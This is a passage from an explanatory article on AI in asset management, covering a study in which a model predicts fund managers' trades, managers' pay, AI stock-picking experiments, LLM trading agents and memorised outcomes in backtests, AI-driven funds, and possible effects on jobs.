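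With AI, investors can subtract the trades that a model predicted, which leaves the non-routine work. That is 1 unit for the skilled manager and 0.1 for the weak one, and investors can pay them accordingly. Skilled managers now have a reason to do more non-routine work.

How much more depends on what effort costs them. Cohen and colleagues set the cost at $e/z$, where $e$ is effort and $z$ is the manager's efficiency, and assume that managers choose the effort that maximises alpha minus this cost. To see how this works, set productivity $A$, routine work $R$ and the output per unit of effort $\theta$ to 1, and set both $a$ and $\rho$ to 0.5. The formula for alpha becomes:

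$$\alpha = \left(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{e}\right)^2$$

The manager adds effort until a little more of it would raise alpha by exactly what it costs:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{e}}\right) = \frac{1}{z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sqrt{e} = \frac{z}{4 - z}$$

| Efficiency (z) | Effort | Cost of effort | Alpha | Alpha minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
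| 3 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Doubling efficiency from 1 to 2 raises effort ninefold and more than doubles alpha. Only the direction of these changes is meaningful, because the units are arbitrary and the size of the changes depends heavily on the assumptions. At an efficiency of 4, the equation has no solution because more effort always earns more than it costs.

In the theory, a manager's pay equals alpha. This does not fit well with the principle that opens the paper, because a manager who made no effort would still have an alpha of 0.25 from routine work and would be paid for it. If a machine did the routine work for free, the first two managers in the table should earn 0.19 and 0.75 rather than 0.44 and 1. Pay equal to alpha also leaves nothing for investors, however skilled the manager.

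An appendix to the paper covers the case where some investors can't interpret the AI's results. If one investor in ten can, and the other nine pay every manager 0.5, the skilled manager earns 0.55 and the weak one 0.49, so pay barely reflects skill.

### What employers already know

Reuter objected that fund companies, which set managers' pay, already know far more than the theory assumes. They have private data on why managers trade, how each trade performs, how much of a return is alpha and how investors' money affects results. He expects AI mainly to narrow the gap between what academics and competitors can measure and what the companies already can. If so, the companies may have been paying for skill, or choosing not to, long before researchers trained an LSTM on their filings.

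He also pointed out that little of the sample comes from after the change that the theory describes. If AI became useful for monitoring managers when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, only 14 months of the data come afterwards. The published accuracy scores stop earlier, in the first quarter of 2023.

The release of ChatGPT is a debatable starting point, since fund companies could have trained an LSTM at any time after 1997. An earlier date would give more data, but the data don't fit the theory very well. Managers who moved away from routine work should have become harder to predict, but the model's accuracy was roughly stable for decades and rose slightly after 2016.

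The paper has no data on pay, so it can't show whether hard-to-predict managers earn more. Reuter did have some, from a 2024 study that he wrote with Del Guercio, Genc and Tran. They took fund managers' incomes from mortgage applications and grouped the managers by the kind of fund they ran:

| | Index funds only | Both kinds | Active funds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 45 | 48 | 650 |
| Mean income | $272,000 | $383,000 | $751,000 |
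| Median income | $222,000 | $254,000 | $380,000 |
| Standard deviation | $202,000 | $330,000 | $1,041,000 |

Reuter expects index fund managers to be the most predictable, because they follow a published list. He considers these figures broadly consistent with the idea that less predictable managers earn more. The difference in means, $479,000, is much too large to be chance, but a few very high earners account for much of it. The difference in medians is only $158,000.

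The figures also don't separate the effect of predictability from other differences between the two jobs. Active managers may work for different companies, in more expensive cities, or on funds that charge more. Reuter said a "crucial next step" is to find out whether, among managers who run only active funds, the less predictable ones earn more.

Even a large pay cut might not lower fees by much. The average fund in Cohen and colleagues' sample has $668 million in assets and a management fee of 0.78%, which comes to $5.2 million a year. It has 3.6 managers, who each run an average of 2.83 funds, or the equivalent of about 1.3 full-time managers. At Reuter's mean income of $751,000, they would cost about $1 million, or 0.14% of the fund's assets. Cutting that by 71% could lower the fee by about 0.1 percentage points. The estimate is rough because it combines averages from different samples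 and years, but it suggests that most of the fee pays for other things, such as analysts, data, marketing and the company's profit.

### Copying a manager and replacing one

A perfect copy of a manager would earn the same return as the manager, before fees. The funds that the LSTM predicted best trailed their peers by 0.42 percentage points over a year, so the easiest managers to copy also had the worst returns. The least predictable fifth had returns worth copying, but the model probably predicts only about half of their decisions correctly.

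A copy of a fund could still be a better deal than the original if it charged less. In 2025, active stock funds charged an average of 0.64% a year and index funds 0.05%. A copy that charged the index fund average would save investors 0.59 percentage points a year, more than the 0.42 points by which the most predictable funds trail. But investors can get the same saving from an index fund, which doesn't copy a manager's mistakes.

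An LSTM that copies a manager also depends on that manager for the latest share counts every quarter. If a fund company dismissed the manager, the LSTM's errors would become part of the record it learns from. The fund company would also need a way to choose new stocks, which the 71% score doesn't test. For example, when another company buys one of the fund's holdings for cash, somebody has to decide where to invest the money.

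At his lecture in Singapore, Cohen compared AI in finance to an autopilot, which works well in stable conditions, but people want a human pilot when something unexpected happens. He also expects the line between routine and non-routine work to keep moving. Once traders find and exploit a profitable pattern, it becomes routine, and managers have to find something new.

### An AI analyst with thirty years of hindsight

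To replace a manager, a system would have to pick good stocks, whether or not that manager would have picked them. Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh built such a system and tested it on US stock funds from 1990 to 2020. Walsh (2025) described the results in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, written for Stanford's business school, where three of the four researchers work.

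Their "AI analyst" is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained it every year on all the data since 1980, using 170 inputs on companies, markets, analysts' forecasts and the economy. They then applied it to 3,337 funds. Each quarter it worked as follows:

1. It sorted stocks into ten groups by expected performance.
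2. Where it could, it swapped a fund's weaker stocks for similar ones with better prospects.
3. It sold especially poor holdings and put the money into an index fund.
4. At the end of the quarter, the researchers recorded the result and went back to the fund's real holdings.

According to Walsh, the managers had produced $2.8 million of benchmark-adjusted returns per quarter, and the AI's changes added another $17.1 million. It improved on 93% of managers. The researchers were so surprised that they spent a year looking for mistakes. The AI did just as well when they let it build portfolios without starting from a human manager's choices. It mostly used simple inputs, such as a company's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares, but combined them in complicated ways.

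The experiment in effect gave one team in 1990 a tool that none of its competitors had. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used it. The model trained only on data from before each quarter, but hindsight may also have helped, because its designers knew how the period had turned out and which inputs later studies had found useful.

### Language models that trade

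Chatbot-style models have a more direct form of hindsight, because their training text describes past events. A model trained on text from 2025 may have learned which stocks soared in 2024, and a test on 2024 prices would then measure recall instead of the ability to predict. Cohen and colleagues' LSTM doesn't have this problem, since it learns only from the data the researchers give it.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, hid stock names and dates from models to try to remove the effect of memory. When one model was given real stock codes, it justified buying a company as a "defensive blue-chip", though its only other data were prices and trading volumes. When the researchers hid the codes and gave it the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 cases. They also asked ten models to guess the hidden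 stocks and dates, and the best got close to both in only 1.5% of cases.

In the main test, ten models traded the 300 large Chinese stocks in the CSI 300 index for 548 trading days, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The researchers then split each model's return into the part due to the whole market, the part due to styles such as momentum, and stock-picking alpha:

| Model | Total return | Stock-picking alpha |
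|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | −4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | −7.4% |
| *CSI 300 index* | *36.9%* | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | −13.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3% | −38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | −43.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8% |

Half of the models beat the index, but only one had a positive stock-picking alpha, and it was barely above zero. Those that beat the index did so because of the rising market and a tilt toward volatile stocks that had recently gone up. The four with the worst returns also traded by far the most, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year. At the test's fees of 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell, replacing a whole portfolio 100 times would cost about 20% of its value.

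In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) used this study to argue that AI is still some way from helping with stock picking. He describes it as a 16-month test, but it lasted about 27 months. His title is broader than the evidence supports, because the models had no news, company accounts or analysts' reports, the test covered one country's market, and newer models have come out since. Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 conventional machine-learning models on the same kind of price data. Several beat the index, including an LSTM that returned 43.9%, but the researchers don't report how much of this was stock-picking alpha.

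In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) gave six models news headlines as they traded the stocks of 56 large American companies in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. The models saw each headline only after the minute it was published. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. Exposure to the market and common styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single successful run is weak evidence of skill. The models were small or mid-sized, and a stronger one might do better.

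Wang also tested memory directly by asking one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual stocks had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. In a follow-up, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), he gave the same model only a company's stock symbol and the dates, and asked whether the shares would beat the market around an earnings announcement. It was right 59.2% of the time for announcements before the end of its training data and 53.3% for later ones. An agent based on Google's Gemini gained 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff when it knew the company's name, and lost 0.26% per announcement after the cutoff.

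A reader can therefore learn a lot about an AI trading record by comparing when the model's training data ends with when the test starts. If the test starts first, good results may come from outcomes that were already in the training data.

### Funds that already use AI

Real funds' records avoid this problem because the funds can't trade in the past. Azar's (2025) *Discussion of “Assessing the Performance of AI-Labelled Portfolios” by Praxmarer and Simon* summarises a study of 67 mutual funds that describe themselves as using AI. The funds did about as well as similar funds without the label and failed to beat the market. They were better at timing the market but worse at picking stocks.

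Azar, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cautioned that the sample is small and that some funds may claim to use AI because it sounds good. Others may use AI without saying so, which would hide any advantage. He also noticed that the AI funds tended to do well until 2022, when other funds caught up.

In his theory, some funds receive an AI signal about what a stock is worth, and their trading moves the price toward that value. Suppose everyone values a stock at $100 until an accurate signal puts it at $110 and halves the uncertainty about its value. Ignoring the discount that investors demand for risk, Azar's equations give:

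| Share of funds that use AI | Price | Profit left for AI users |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100.20 | $9.80 |
| 50% | $106.67 | $3.33 |
| 100% | $110.00 | $0 |

Hedge funds' returns seem to have followed this pattern. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) examined 7,896 US hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned using AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. Before 2017, these funds outperformed other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or 6 points a year, according to NBER's *The Digest* (2026). Since then, their lead has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for the funds that adopted AI first.

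The decline doesn't seem to come from funds crowding into the same trades. The average correlation between two AI-driven funds' returns was 0.02, compared with 0.12 for other hedge funds. AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same company by about 0.35 points a month, which suggests that the strategy mattered, not just the firm's quality.

Two other studies suggest that AI can still give an advantage. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's release earned 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of investment company saw no significant gain. Hu and colleagues measured how closely mutual funds' holdings matched machine-learning forecasts, and found that this match was more strongly linked to performance after 2010 than before. Their method can detect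 funds that trade as if they used AI, whereas Chen and colleagues relied on what funds disclose, so the two teams may be describing different funds.

### What a fund buyer can do with the result

Someone choosing a fund can't look up how predictable its manager is. Cohen and colleagues don't list scores for individual funds, and no public source of such scores had turned up by early December 2026. A large pension fund could buy the data and train its own model, but most people couldn't.

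Investors would gain little by choosing funds for traits associated with unpredictable trading. In Cohen and colleagues' regressions, an extra $1 million of the managers' own money in a fund is associated with prediction accuracy 3 percentage points lower, which is in turn associated with an annual return about 0.03 percentage points higher. That is less than $3 a year on $10,000. Paying more for an unpredictable manager makes even less sense. A management fee 0.25 percentage points higher costs $25 a year on $10,000, while the lower accuracy associated with it corresponds to about 17 cents a year in extra return.

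Even a buyer with perfect information about predictability would have to weigh it against fees. On $10,000, the least predictable fifth beat their peers by $36 a year, but an active stock fund costs $59 a year more than an index fund at 2025's average fees. The study's average expense ratio, 1.26%, would make the comparison worse for active funds, but it is out of date because it covers funds back to the 1990s.

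An index fund holds the whole index, including stocks that a given active manager would never buy, so it doesn't make the predictable 71% of that manager's trades. Powell's advice in *AI can predict 71% of what your fund manager does*, which is based on the study, is wrong on this point. Powell recommends getting the routine 71% at the price of an index fund and paying active fees, if at all, only to managers who consistently trade in ways a machine can't anticipate.

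Powell writes for The Evidence-Based Investor, a site produced by a company that makes marketing content for financial advisers. He also says that the positions the model failed to predict did better by 0.79% over four quarters, but that figure is the gap between the least and most predictable funds. The gap for positions is 0.91 points a year.

The arithmetic on how fees compound over 20 years is sound, but it doesn't depend on how many of managers' trades the LSTM predicted. The case for low fees was strong before the study, and the finding that 71% of trades were predictable adds little to it.

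If scores became available, they might not help investors for long. In Cohen and colleagues' theory, managers who can prove their skill keep all the alpha. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that higher fees could partly or completely cancel investors' gains.

### Trading erratically to look skilled

Managers would also respond to published scores. Cohen and colleagues write in their conclusion that managers might "obfuscate and change behavior" to make themselves harder to predict. They don't explain how, but small trades would make it easy, because any change of 1% or more in a position counts as a buy or a sell.

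If the model would correctly predict 71 of a fund's 100 equal positions, including at least 14 that the manager plans to leave alone, the manager could lower the score from 71% to 57% by trading 1.1% of each of 14 such positions. Given the average and spread of scores in the study, that would probably put the fund among the least predictable fifth. These trades would total only 0.15% of the fund's assets. If trading costs 0.3% of the amount traded, they would cost a fund of average size about $3,100 a quarter.

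A manager couldn't know exactly which predictions to spoil, but could still trade a few extra positions. Choosing those buys and sells at random would stop the model from learning the new pattern.

These trades wouldn't improve returns, so investors who also looked at performance might eventually notice. That could take many years, because luck affects a single fund's returns far more than predictability does. In the meantime, weak managers could again hide among strong ones, by making random trades instead of routine ones. The theory rules this out by assuming that non-routine work always takes effort, and that weak managers therefore wouldn't find it worthwhile to imitate.

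A score that weighted each trade by its value would be harder to manipulate, since a manager would have to make large random trades to change it. Checking whether the surprising trades made money would help even more. A fund company could do this with its internal records, which is one more reason to think employers can judge managers better than outsiders.

### Jobs in asset management

Cohen expects AI to change work in finance and to create new roles. Asked about careers at his lecture in Singapore, he said the emphasis would shift "toward judgment, problem framing, and innovation" and away from carrying out routine processes. DeHaan, who said he was speculating, told Walsh that there would probably always be a role for "clever humans" who can think of strategies nobody has tried.

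Neither prediction follows from the 71% figure. Cohen and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed set of managers, so it can describe how their effort and pay might change but not how many keep their jobs. By early December 2026, no count of the asset management jobs AI has created or eliminated had turned up. The available evidence is about how firms use AI, which is a poor guide to employment because the same tool can replace one analyst and make another more productive.

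Most hedge fund firms use AI, but few let it choose investments. In a survey by the industry's trade body, 95% of fund managers said they used generative AI at work, up from 86% in 2023 (Pai, 2025, *Hedge funds accelerate Gen AI adoption as investor scrutiny rises, AIMA finds*). According to NBER's summary of Chen and colleagues' study, AI-driven funds made up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and held about $12 billion in assets in 2024. The two figures measure different things, but together they fit Cohen's remark that most organisations are still cautious and use AI mainly to support routine tasks.

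Hiring AI specialists doesn't seem to be enough to improve returns. Once Hu and colleagues accounted for how closely a fund's holdings matched machine-learning forecasts, the share of AI specialists at the fund's company no longer predicted its performance. They suggest many of these specialists work on things other than investing.

Index funds may threaten fund managers' jobs more than a model that imitates managers does. Index funds now hold more than half of the assets in US long-term funds, and tracking an index takes far fewer stock pickers than trying to beat one. Only 45 of the 743 managers in Reuter's income data, or 6%, ran nothing but index funds, though his sample may not be representative.
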